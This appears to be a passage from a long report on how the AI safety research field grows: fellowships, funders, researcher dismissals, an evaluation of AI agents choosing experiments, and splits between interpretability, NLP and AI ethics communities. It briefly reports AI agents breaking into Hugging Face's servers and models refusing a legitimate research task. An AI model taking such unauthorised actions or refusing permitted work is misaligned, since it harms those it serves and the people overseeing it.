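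One week of the course covers interpretability. Participants build a small transformer, use TransformerLens to repeat published results such as the Mary and John study, and learn about sparse autoencoders. On average, they rated their skill in interpretability at 3.7 out of 10 before the course and 6.4 after it. Several found the week too fast, and some got only about halfway through the material. Participants guessed that learning the material alone would have taken 2.4 weeks, while those two courses earlier guessed 3.5. AI tutors may account for some of the difference. These figures come from surveys, so they measure confidence better than ability.

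The physicist's next step might be MATS, a fellowship in which newcomers spend ten or twelve weeks on a research project with an experienced mentor. The deadline for its autumn 2026 cohort fell two days after ARENA's interpretability week ended. For the summer cohort, MATS had about 2,200 applicants for 120 places. A language model screened out people who clearly fell short and helped to score the rest. The best 600 or so then applied to specific mentors, who ranked them. MATS gave each summer fellow a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, and housing, meals and travel.

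Some AI companies run their own fellowships. According to *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, Anthropic pays fellows $3,850 a week for four months and provides about $15,000 a month for computing, or roughly $125,000 per person in total. More than 40 percent of the first cohort then joined the company full-time. The program lets Anthropic see people's work for months before hiring them.

ARENA is cheaper. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records a grant of £845,790 for the programme, which Open Philanthropy recommended in January 2025. ARENA 5.0, 6.0 and 7.0 had 28, 27 and 29 participants respectively. If the grant covered all three courses and was the only income, each participant cost about £10,000.

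People who cannot leave a job or family for months are mostly shut out of these programmes, whatever their ability. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes a 14-week, part-time alternative. This programme helps beginners get started, but they would still need to find a mentor and a job afterwards.

### What the programmes add

MATS reports that, among fellows who finished before 2025, 80 percent work directly in AI safety or security and 10 percent have co-founded organisations that are still active. Organisations founded by alumni include Apollo Research and Timaeus, which researches developmental interpretability.

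People who work in the field do not always have secure jobs. In December 2024, MATS reported on a group of 36 fellows who had stayed on for an extension after the main programme. Within five months of finishing, 61 percent were working full-time on AI safety. But 33 percent were doing independent research, which often depends on short grants, and only 6 percent worked at technical safety organisations. Another 17 percent had not found a job.

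None of these figures is compared with a control group, and the programmes choose people who would probably have done well anyway. ARENA selects applicants partly for how likely they are to pursue AI safety, so one would expect many of them to do so. At the end of the summer course, six of the 26 participants had full-time safety jobs lined up, but all six had their offers before the course began. Another six were in the middle of a hiring process, and two of these processes began because the participants were on the course.

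The missing comparison also makes it hard to say what a programme costs for what it achieves. Suppose a programme spends c on each participant, a share p of participants end up in the field, and a share q of them would have done so without it. The cost of each additional researcher is then

c / (p − q)

MATS spent $27,000 on a fellow's stipend and computing. If 80 percent of fellows enter the field, but 60 percent of all fellows would have done so anyway, each additional researcher costs $135,000. If only 20 percent would have entered anyway, the cost is $45,000. Housing and staff would raise both costs. The 60 and 20 percent figures are invented, because nobody knows the real one.

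The MATS training programme could estimate its effect on participants' careers fairly cheaply. Mentors already rank their applicants and keep a waiting list, so the programme could fill some places by lottery among applicants near the cut-off, then ask all of those applicants two years later what they are doing. Mentors might dislike giving up some choice, but these are the applicants they find hardest to tell apart. Even without a lottery, following up people who narrowly missed a place would give better evidence than surveying alumni.

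In the most recent survey of MATS alumni, 123 chose to reply, and MATS warns that successful alumni are overrepresented. When asked how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A stronger CV or a reference helps alumni compete for jobs and may help employers choose between candidates, but if the number of jobs is fixed, it does not enlarge the field.

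Some of the training also benefits work outside safety. In a 2024 MATS survey, three alumni described themselves as working on AI capabilities. At Anthropic, two of them worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its general knowledge and ability. Three is a small number, but it could be an undercount if alumni who move into such work are less inclined to answer a safety programme's survey.

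The number of jobs may soon limit the field's growth more than the number of courses does. MATS began running three cohorts a year in 2026. At 120 people each, that would be 360 fellows a year, compared with about 600 full-time equivalents in all of technical AI safety in 2025. Some fellows work on policy or already have jobs, but many will need new employers or existing ones that expand.

### A few funders

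Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has paid for almost every stage of this path. Besides the ARENA grant, it recommended $2,321,550 for research projects in the winter 2024–25 MATS cohort and $200,000 for a 2025 conference in the ILIAD series. Its *AI Safety Support* (2024) lists a further $2,381,609 for two MATS cohorts. Alumni who start an organisation may apply to the same funder, and Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* includes $1,557,000 for Timaeus. Coefficient Giving also mentors fellows inside MATS. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, these fellows get about as much freedom as a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving.

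The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs the largest public programme, the Alignment Project, which launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* lists grants of up to £1 million, or occasionally more. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, published in the first half of 2026, reports that the total had reached £27 million. The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and funded 60. The winners include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control.

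AI companies supply part of this funding. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also partners. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assess the proposals, so contributing does not let a company choose which ones are funded. AISI might still hesitate to choose a theme that would embarrass several of its partners, although there is no evidence that it has.

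A small number of funders can act quickly. When Horowitz criticised the conservative law firms, a few foundations read the report and changed course, which thousands of small donors could hardly have done. But if the main funder of AI safety misjudges a research approach, that approach can lose its course, fellowships and research groups at once, and people who expect to apply to that funder again have a reason to keep their criticism mild. Neoliberalism, the free-market movement, grew from a small meeting in 1938 into a leading economic ideology, but Muehlhauser thinks its strategy may not work for ideas that do not benefit rich funders.

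AI companies are rich funders, and they benefit somewhat from interpretability because engineers who understand a model can fix it more easily. The companies have less commercial reason to fund research that might show a product should not be released, so universities, governments and independent foundations would have to pay for much of it.

### Working for the company under study

Interpretability researchers depend on AI companies for jobs even more than for grants. In the 2025 head count, about a third of the people listed under interpretability worked at Anthropic. A company job brings a good salary, a lot of computing power and access to models that outsiders cannot inspect. It also lets the employer decide what researchers may work on and who they may discuss it with.

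In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over what it called a "breach of trust", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

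The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also wrote in the letter that they feared the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

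Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled. We also don't know whether the dismissals have made other employees more cautious. A company with valuable secrets does need rules about sharing them, and a researcher can break such a rule with good intentions. But part of these researchers' work was to inform people outside the company, and the company decided when they had shared too much. A university researcher studying the same model from outside could speak more freely but would know much less about it.

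Researchers have some protection because they can move between employers. A researcher who loses one job may find another at a rival company, a non-profit or AISI, and the more such employers there are, the less any one of them can damage a career. It is hard to tell from MATS's survey how its alumni are spread among employers. The survey lists all 18 members of one cohort at leading AI companies and 94 percent of them at AI safety organisations, so the categories must overlap or contain mistakes.

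### When AI agents run the experiments

Fellowships and junior jobs pay people largely to run experiments, and AI agents can now do much of this work. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments and learn from the results. It used eight machine-learning tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. In each attempt, a model or a human expert decided which experiments to run, and a second AI model wrote the code and reported back. The second model was the same in every attempt, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use one high-end chip for up to 40 hours.

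Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best expert attempt. Their main measure is

compute multiplier = expert's chip time / model's chip time

for reaching the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models they tested, averaged 2.3. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were few tasks and the results varied greatly between them. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and an attempt by an expert $9,123, including salary, so the price of one expert attempt would buy about 32 by the model.

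The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months since 2023. The speed at which models reach a good result has therefore improved faster than their ability to surpass it.

The tasks were easier to score than most safety research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the multiplier of an older model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. Interpretability researchers usually work under something like this hidden-scoring condition, since they have no agreed way to score an explanation. TasteVal also gave every participant the problem to solve, so it does not test whether a model can find a problem worth solving.

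Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Most adjusted or combined published methods, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, but the experts were better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest of them began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment in this way. In research on emergent misalignment, where a second training run can reverse a finding, failing to repeat experiments would quickly produce false results.

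Budgets already seem to be shifting from people to machines. In summer 2026, computing made up 44 percent of a MATS fellow's combined stipend and computing budget. For the autumn cohort, MATS offered $5,000 a month as a stipend and $8,000 for computing, which raises the share to 62 percent. Fellows can spend computing money on many things besides AI agents, so this is only weak evidence of a shift.

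Mentors with $9,000 and a well-defined question will increasingly give the work to an AI agent. The newcomers who would once have done it then lose a first project, as mathematics students have, as well as the pay. This could leave the field short of the people it will need most, those who can spot a wrong result. Researchers learn to distrust surprising results largely by producing a few that turn out to be wrong, and someone who has never run an experiment may not notice when an agent has failed to repeat one. But a beginner with a dozen agents can attempt a project that used to need a team, and may learn from such mistakes sooner. Training programmes could encourage this by asking fellows to find errors in an agent's work as well as produce their own results.

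AI agents also make researchers more dependent on the AI companies, which would then supply much of the field's labour as well as many of its jobs. Safety researchers often need to do things that look harmful, such as training a model to misbehave, and a company that tightens its rules on misuse could unintentionally stop an outside group's experiments. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused one of the eight TasteVal tasks.

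## Conflict with established fields and splits between communities

A young research group needs recruits, referees and places to publish, and the established fields nearby control most of these. Those fields can shut the group out if it antagonises them. A group that ignores them may grow quickly but spend years on problems they have already solved.

### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

Cryonics means preserving people at very low temperatures once medicine can no longer keep them alive, in the hope that future doctors will revive them. Molecular nanotechnology is Eric Drexler's proposal for tiny machines that would build almost anything by joining atoms precisely. Cryonics has had advocates since the 1960s and molecular nanotechnology since the mid-1980s, but Muehlhauser found that neither had attracted much money or scientific attention. Cryonics companies had preserved only about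 250 people by 2015.

Advocates of molecular nanotechnology and cryonics wrote for the general public before they had done much technical work. Their press coverage irritated chemists and cryobiologists (who study the effects of cold on living things). These scientists saw ideas with no compelling evidence get more attention than their own research, and some wrongly assumed that the ideas had also attracted a lot of funding. The advocates also spoke dismissively of chemistry and cryobiology, although these fields were the obvious places to look for recruits and grants.

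According to a history by the cryonicist Mike Darwin, cryobiologists called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. The cryobiologists also changed a professional society's bylaws to keep cryonicists from joining, and urged California's board of funeral directors and embalmers to shut them down. When cryobiologists threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, cryonicists had to build their own. Darwin was a party to the quarrel, so his account may be biased. The US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative likewise largely excluded Drexler, and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science. Most of what people now call nanotechnology is work of that kind, so the field that passed Bettencourt and Kaiser's co-authorship test is mostly not the one Drexler proposed.

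Muehlhauser is very uncertain whether any of this slowed the two fields down. The fields' central claims may be weak enough to explain the slow growth by themselves, since scientists would probably have avoided doubtful ideas however politely advocates presented them.

A new field can succeed despite being rude to an established one, as law and economics did. Douglas Baird recalled that scholars such as Richard Posner would study family law for six weeks and then write articles saying that everything everyone said about it was 100 percent wrong. The family lawyers would reply that they were only 80 percent wrong. The movement still became dominant in much of legal scholarship, because it had its own funders and produced arguments that other scholars had to answer. Bioethicists also prospered, despite annoying many doctors. Hostility probably does the most damage to a group that has few results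 and depends on its critics for recruits, though a handful of cases can't establish this.

### Two groups studying language models

Mechanistic interpretability researchers had a milder dispute with researchers in neighbouring fields, mostly about credit. Natural language processing (NLP), also called computational linguistics, is the study of how computers can handle human language. By 2016, some NLP researchers were looking inside neural networks for signs of grammar. In November 2018 they held the first BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting networks that process language. It immediately became one of the most popular workshops at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences, and the ACL gave the subject its own conference track in 2020.

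In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Saphra and Wiegreffe trace how a separate group then grew up beside this one. Both have published in the older tradition, so they write partly as participants. Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for his work on image networks. He wanted to distinguish the study of circuits, groups of connected units that together do a particular job, from saliency, the dominant method in image research. Saliency highlights the pixels that most influence a network's answer, and researchers were becoming sceptical of it. Studying circuits was new in image research, but when Olah's colleagues turned to language models in 2021, NLP researchers had already been examining those models' individual units, attention heads and layers for years.

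Most of the newcomers did not know these researchers. Many came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. They were often drawn by the argument that language models could threaten humanity's survival and that understanding them would reduce the danger. The MATS fellowship became a main route into the field. Until mid-2023, the newcomers shared most of their results on forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, and some opposed formal publication as too risky. Many NLP researchers therefore did not know the newcomers existed. The newcomers may have taken the absence of NLP researchers from the forums as a lack of interest.

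Machine-learning researchers could easily overlook NLP because they tended to regard language as an application and images as the core of their subject. Saphra found that over three times as many ICML 2020 papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference. Later, popular guides to mechanistic interpretability started their reading lists on language models with work from 2021 or 2022, so beginners who relied on them could miss the earlier work entirely.

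### Reinventing the probe

The most frequent complaint was that the newcomers were rediscovering old methods such as probing, which NLP researchers were using by 2016. To test whether a network distinguishes nouns from verbs, for example, a researcher runs thousands of sentences through it, saves the activations for each word, and trains a probe to predict from them whether the word is a noun or a verb. Even if the probe is right 95 percent of the time on new sentences, that doesn't necessarily show that the network has learned the distinction.

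By 2019 NLP researchers knew that this conclusion does not follow. The probe may have learned the task by itself, for example by memorising that "table" is usually a noun. Some probes even seemed to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained network. One remedy is to train the same probe on a network with random weights and calculate

gain = accuracy on the trained network − accuracy on the random network

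If the two accuracies were a hypothetical 95 and 90 percent, the network's training would account for only 5 points. Even a large difference shows only that the information is present, so researchers also began to alter the activations and check whether the network's behaviour changed.

When the newcomers took up probes, some of their studies had the same weaknesses. In 2023 Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher at MIT, joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, welcomed one paper on reading and controlling a model's internal representations as important work, but complained that it failed to engage with about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines.

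In a popular guide, Neel Nanda also misattributed activation patching, the method used in the study of Mary and John. He credited it to a 2022 paper about editing the facts a model has learned, but two other teams had applied it to neural networks in 2020. He also classed the method as mechanistic and the 2022 paper as non-mechanistic, even though that paper used the method.

Nanda wrote in the guide that the newcomers' work "feels distinct" because of its culture, research taste and ideas about what counts as good evidence, but did not strictly define their field. According to *Unboxing the Black Box*, the newcomers also argued that detailed, mechanistic explanations gave them deeper insight into how models behave.

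The discovery of induction heads gives some support to the claim that the newer group's work "feels distinct". Given the text "A B A B A", a language model can predict "B" because some attention heads find the earlier "A" and others look at what came after it. NLP researchers had mostly described attention heads one at a time. The discovery explained how pairs of heads work together, and Saphra and Wiegreffe say that it excited NLP researchers too. But "feels distinct" is not a useful test, because an outsider can apply it only by knowing who wrote the paper. Andreas suspected that the difference was mainly the authors' social network.

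The complaints about rediscovery come largely from social media posts. The posts show that several prominent researchers were annoyed, but nobody seems to have counted how often the newcomers repeated old results.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of the label, two based on method and two on community. The table shows how they apply to three kinds of study.

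| Meaning | What it covers | The work on induction heads | An NLP researcher's probe | A newcomer's test of a model's answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal steps inside a network | Yes | No | No |
| Broad technical | Any research on a network's internals | Yes | Yes | No |
| Narrow cultural | Any research by the newcomers' community | Yes | No | Yes |
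| Broad cultural | Any research on AI interpretability | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some researchers want an even stricter technical definition of "mechanistic interpretability", one that requires a complete causal path from a network's input to its output. The work on induction heads would not meet this definition, because it does not explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern. In practice, people have come to use the term more broadly. Newcomers have even adopted methods related to saliency, which Olah had introduced the term to exclude.

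By 2024 many NLP researchers were calling their work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe half-jokingly attribute this to students needing advisers, funders needing people to give grants to, and free pizza. Charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, had given out millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability. A researcher could therefore attract students and money by describing an existing project as mechanistic.

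Counts of the field also depend heavily on which meaning is used. *Unboxing the Black Box* found only 23 publications from 2024 that used the term, whereas *Mechanist* (2026) maps about 13,000 studies relevant to the subject. The two cover different years and databases, but much of the gap arises because the first searched for a phrase and the second for a kind of research.

### Whether the two groups have merged

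The best evidence of a merger is that members of the two groups now write papers together. The 2025 review of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues has 29 authors, including Mor Geva, an NLP researcher at Tel Aviv University, as well as Nanda and researchers at Anthropic and Apollo Research. Belinkov and Wiegreffe, who had both written about the split, co-authored *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability.

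Workshops have merged less completely. Geva and Nanda helped organise a workshop on mechanistic interpretability at ICML 2024, and established NLP researchers often speak at such meetings. Few mechanistic interpretability researchers have gone to NLP meetings, although Belinkov publicly invited them to submit papers to ACL conferences and BlackboxNLP held a panel discussion with them in 2023. In a November 2024 talk, Saphra and Wiegreffe reported that the newcomers still rarely attended either. ACL's restrictions on preprints had discouraged people who were used to posting results immediately, but ACL had dropped these by then. BlackboxNLP remains a separate workshop and held its eighth meeting in Suzhou in November 2025, but that year it adopted *MIB*, a test with "mechanistic" in its name, as the basis for a competition.

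Some newer papers cite both traditions. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) cites work from the Suzhou workshop, and *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) cites Saphra and Wiegreffe's history alongside the newcomers' study of names in GPT-2 Small. These are only examples. To measure how often the groups cite each other, researchers would need to calculate what share of the references in each group's workshop papers go to the other group, and compare it with the share expected if authors ignored group membership.

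The two groups still differ in vocabulary. *Mechanist* reports that researchers often describe closely related mechanisms in different terms. *Unboxing the Black Box* stated in November 2025 that academics had not broadly adopted the word "mechanistic". This is hard to reconcile with Saphra and Wiegreffe's account unless it refers to academics outside NLP. The groups have partly merged, in that their leading members collaborate, but they still hold separate meetings and probably read different work.

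Researchers in explainable AI, who try to make the decisions of machine-learning systems understandable, have had less success in taking part in the discussion. In one forum discussion, a critic asked why the newcomers' histories of interpretability leave out explainable AI, and argued that the newcomers' methods keep failing in ways that explainable AI research had already documented.

### AI safety and AI ethics

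A larger divide separates AI safety from AI ethics, the study of harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Some ethics researchers argue that talk of human extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Some engineers reply that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague for them to know what to change in a model. *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* (2026) attributes the conflict mostly to misunderstandings, including the idea that the two fields compete for a fixed pool of attention and resources. In *Views on AI Aren't Binary* (2024), Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas argue that the division into two camps is an inaccurate picture of the debate.

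Roytburg and Miller measured the divide with co-authorship data. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. A search for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms reduced these to 11,831. A language model then removed papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. Each paper received a score:

score = safety terms found / (safety terms found + ethics terms found)

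A paper with a score of 1 is pure safety, one with a score of 0 is pure ethics, and anything in between is mixed. Only 609 papers, or 9.5 percent, were mixed. Roytburg and Miller scored each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers, and analysed the network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers.

They found that 83.1 percent of the links in this network joined people on the same side. The figure was 73.5 percent for links involving a safety researcher and 68.2 percent for links involving an ethics researcher. The overall figure is higher than both because a link across the divide counts in both of the separate figures but only once in the total. These percentages imply that out of every 100 links, about 47 join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethics researchers, and 17 cross the divide. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to side, only about 51 of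 the 100 would have joined people on the same side.

Their other results are weaker evidence of a divide. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between the two sides, which Roytburg and Miller take to mean that exchange depends on a few brokers. But when they assigned the labels at random, the figure was 52.9 percent. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having many co-authors, and would exist without any divide.

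Roytburg and Miller also counted how many pairs of authors were connected by a chain of at most five links. Of the pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, 16.9 percent were connected this way, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were random. Within each side, the figures were 23.6 percent for safety and 15.0 percent for ethics, according to an appendix to their preprint. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly better connected to safety researchers than to one another, so much of the apparent separation may reflect how loosely connected ethics research is.

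### Problems with the sorting

By their own definitions, Roytburg and Miller can't be right to describe the 83 percent as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. A paper by a safety-only author and an ethics-only author would count towards both their scores, so at least one of them would no longer work exclusively in one field. Links between safety and ethics must therefore involve mixed authors whom Roytburg and Miller assigned to one side or the other. Mixed authors make up 51 percent of the network, so a different rule for assigning them could change the result considerably.

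Sorting people by their papers also makes co-authors look alike, because a shared paper counts towards both of their scores and pushes them towards the same side. Comparing the result with random labels does not correct for this, because random labels are assigned without regard to who shares a paper. A fairer test would classify the two authors in each pair using only the papers they wrote without each other.

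The search terms are another source of error. In a test on papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled by hand, the safety terms wrongly matched 41 percent of the papers they should have excluded, and the ethics terms wrongly matched 56 percent. Roytburg and Miller added the language model for this reason, and it agreed well with human judges about which papers to keep. But they still used the search terms to decide whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics.

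Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to reclassify 4,317 of the same papers under a narrower definition of safety, centred on highly capable systems, misuse and loss of control. The new labels matched 81 percent of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27 percent of their safety labels. Most of the other papers they had labelled as safety were about the reliability of ordinary models or had no safety focus. Roytburg and Miller's "safety" group is therefore much broader than the community this history has followed, which could be more or less isolated from ethics than they found.

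Silva and Oduro's own data, from 69,290 papers at ten conferences, suggest that AI safety and AI ethics differ more in method than in where they publish. Nearly all the safety papers appeared at general machine-learning and NLP conferences, as did about two-thirds of the ethics papers. Only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers appeared at the three specialised ethics conferences. Thirty-eight percent of safety papers analysed the inside of a model, compared with 2 percent of ethics papers. About 10 percent of ethics papers studied people, compared with about 1 percent of safety papers.

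The topics of AI ethics and AI safety research may still be converging. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers and found that they had become more similar over the years, mainly because safety papers had moved closer to ethics. Both fields now study opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that some of the recent similarity may come from AI writing tools, which make prose more alike.

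### What separation costs and what it protects

A split between communities does the most harm when one has already found a mistake that the other is about to make. A newcomer who does not know the literature on probes can spend months on a study and then draw a conclusion that a comparison with a random network would have ruled out. Duplicated work is less serious, because a second team that unknowingly repeats a finding wastes some time but also confirms the result.

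A group can also miss faults in its own tools. Silva and Oduro found several studies showing that toxicity filters and alignment training, which are meant to make AI safe, can harm speakers of African American English. The researchers published these findings as work on ethics, so an engineer who reads only safety papers may never learn of the problem. Of the 254 papers that dealt with race in some depth, only three described racial harm in safety terms. Silva and Oduro conclude that whether a harm counts as a catastrophe or as bias depends on who suffers it. The counts could also reflect a simpler division of labour, in which safety researchers leave the subject to specialists.

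On the other hand, a new approach may need protection from people who already think it will fail. Some NLP researchers argued that nobody could explain a large model by adding up what its individual units do. If the researchers studying circuits had depended on these critics for grants and publications, they might have given up before finding out what the approach could achieve. Similarly, André Lwoff could study dormant phages partly because he had not adopted the phage group's standard viruses, which never lie dormant. Philosophers have also argued formally for keeping groups apart for a time.

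Separate referees and funders protect a group, but most of the harm from a split comes from not reading the other field's work. A group can therefore avoid much of the harm without giving up its independence. The newcomers could have used the older group's baselines for probes and still published on their own forums. Similarly, cryonicists could have learned from cryobiologists without accepting their judgment of cryonics, though insulting the cryobiologists made this harder.

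Joint meetings help people learn what they have missed if they attend the same sessions. The Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025) reports on the first conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, held in Paris that February. Roytburg and Miller presented their study at the second conference and pointed out that the association's call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that groups that share a venue without engaging with each other can keep rediscovering each other's ideas.

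The simplest problem is that people cannot look up a method whose name they don't know, and better search tools would help with this. *Mechanist* links its 13,000 studies by subject, setting and method, and includes research blogs that academic databases leave out. A beginner who has just thought of training a classifier on a model's activations could use it to find the older work on probes, including warnings about them.

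## Why a community can settle on the wrong method

Researchers can commit to a poor method even if they read everything their neighbours publish. Premature lock-in happens when a community commits to one method or measure before the alternatives have had a fair test. Economists and philosophers have built simple mathematical models in which people who each make a reasonable choice together end up with the worse option. These models show how lock-in could happen, but there is much less evidence about how often it does.

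### Increasing returns

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, by the economist W. Brian Arthur (1989), studies people who choose between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. *Path Dependence*, an article on economic history, gives the example of railways, which benefit more from a track gauge when more connecting lines use it.

An invented example shows how chance can decide which technology a community adopts. Half of all newcomers prefer technology A by 2 points, and the other half prefer B by 2 points. Each existing user of A adds 1 point to its value for everyone, while each existing user of B adds 2 points to B's value, so B would be better once many people used it. But there is a one in eight chance that the first three newcomers all prefer A. If they do, a fourth newcomer who prefers B gets 3 points from A and only 2 from B,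 so they choose A, as does everyone after them. With 100 users, A has gained 100 points, while B would have gained 200.

In an earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur wrote that small events "are not always averaged away". With increasing returns, early luck can permanently decide which technology wins, whereas with ordinary goods its effect fades as more people choose. Arthur also found that the winner is hard to predict, that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not dislodge it, and that people's expectations can make lock-in more likely. A student who expects a method to dominate has a reason to learn it now, which helps it to dominate.

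Research methods often become more useful as more people adopt them, because a popular method has better software and tutorials, more supervisors who can teach it and more referees who can judge it. In AI safety, sparse autoencoders may be an example of lock-in.

Popularity alone is not evidence of lock-in, since people also adopt good methods. According to a sceptical article published by FindLaw, lock-in is an economic failure only if a better alternative exists, people know about it, and switching to it would not cost much. This test is sensible for a railway track gauge but hard to apply to research, because nobody can know that an alternative is better until some people have spent years on it, and by then the community may have stopped looking.

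### Giving up too soon

The philosopher Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) examines this problem with a model adapted from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Researchers choose between an old method, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every researcher uses whichever method looks better to them. They see their own results and those of the people they are connected to, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Using the old method reveals nothing about the new one, so if everyone goes back to the old method, the group never returns to the new one, even if it is better.

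In Zollman's first example, four medical researchers put the probability that a new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only the last two try it. The treatment is better, but both get a discouraging result. Each such result has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. After all four share their results, even the most optimistic researcher's probability falls to 0.46, so everyone abandons the treatment. If that researcher had seen only their own result, their probability would have been about 0.56 and they would have tried the treatment again.

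The cost of sharing is easier to calculate with two teams. Suppose that the old method succeeds half the time and the new one 60 percent of the time. Neither team knows the second figure, and both start with uniform beliefs, which means that they consider every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After s successes in n trials, their estimate of the success rate is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Each team tries the new method five times and drops it for good if the estimate is below one half. Two successes give an estimate of 3/7, so a team that sees two or fewer drops the method. The probability of this is

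0.4⁵ + 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴ + 10 × 0.6² × 0.4³ = 0.317

If the teams work separately, the probability that both drop the method is 0.317², or 0.101. If they pool their ten trials, they both drop it when they see four or fewer successes, which has a probability of 0.166.

| Outcome | Working apart | Pooling results |
|---|---|---|
| Both teams drop the better method | 10.1% | 16.6% |
| One drops it and the other continues | 43.3% | 0% |
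| Both continue | 46.6% | 83.4% |

Keeping the two teams separate makes it more likely that at least one continues with the better method, but 43 percent of the time the other team uses the worse one. On average, 1.37 of the two separate teams continue with the better method, compared with 1.67 when they pool results. Separation is therefore better than pooling only if the team that continues with the better method can later persuade the other to switch.

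Working apart also makes it more likely that some team will keep using a bad method. If the new method succeeded only 40 percent of the time, at least one separate team would continue with it 53 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for pooled teams. Keeping a bad method is easier to correct than dropping a good one, because a team collects more evidence about a method only while using it.

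The astronomers who published the first image of a black hole in 2019 combined the two approaches. Four teams made images from the same data without consulting each other, then compared them. They wanted to avoid a shared mistake in processing the data, which is a slightly different danger from the one in Zollman's model. But they too benefited from working separately, without staying apart for long.

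Zollman tested the idea on larger groups by simulation. In one arrangement, the researchers formed a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results. In another, one person in the ring was also connected to everybody. In the third, everyone saw everyone's results. Across 10,000 runs for each arrangement and group size, the ring found the better method most often and the fully connected group least often, but the fully connected group was the fastest and the ring the slowest.

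He then tried every possible network of three to six people. Among the six-person networks, the share of possible links that existed predicted success better than any other common measure of a network's shape. Four of the five most reliable networks had so few links that removing any one of them would have split the group in two. Groups with more links did worse because discouraging results reached everybody at once. Having one very influential member did not seem to matter in itself. When only one person still used the new method, a fully connected group was almost three times as likely as the most reliable network to have nobody using it in the next round.

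A network with a slightly higher chance of success could take much longer to succeed, and Zollman did not claim that accuracy always matters more than speed. If the old method was better, every network eventually settled on it, and more links made this happen faster.

### How hard the problem has to be

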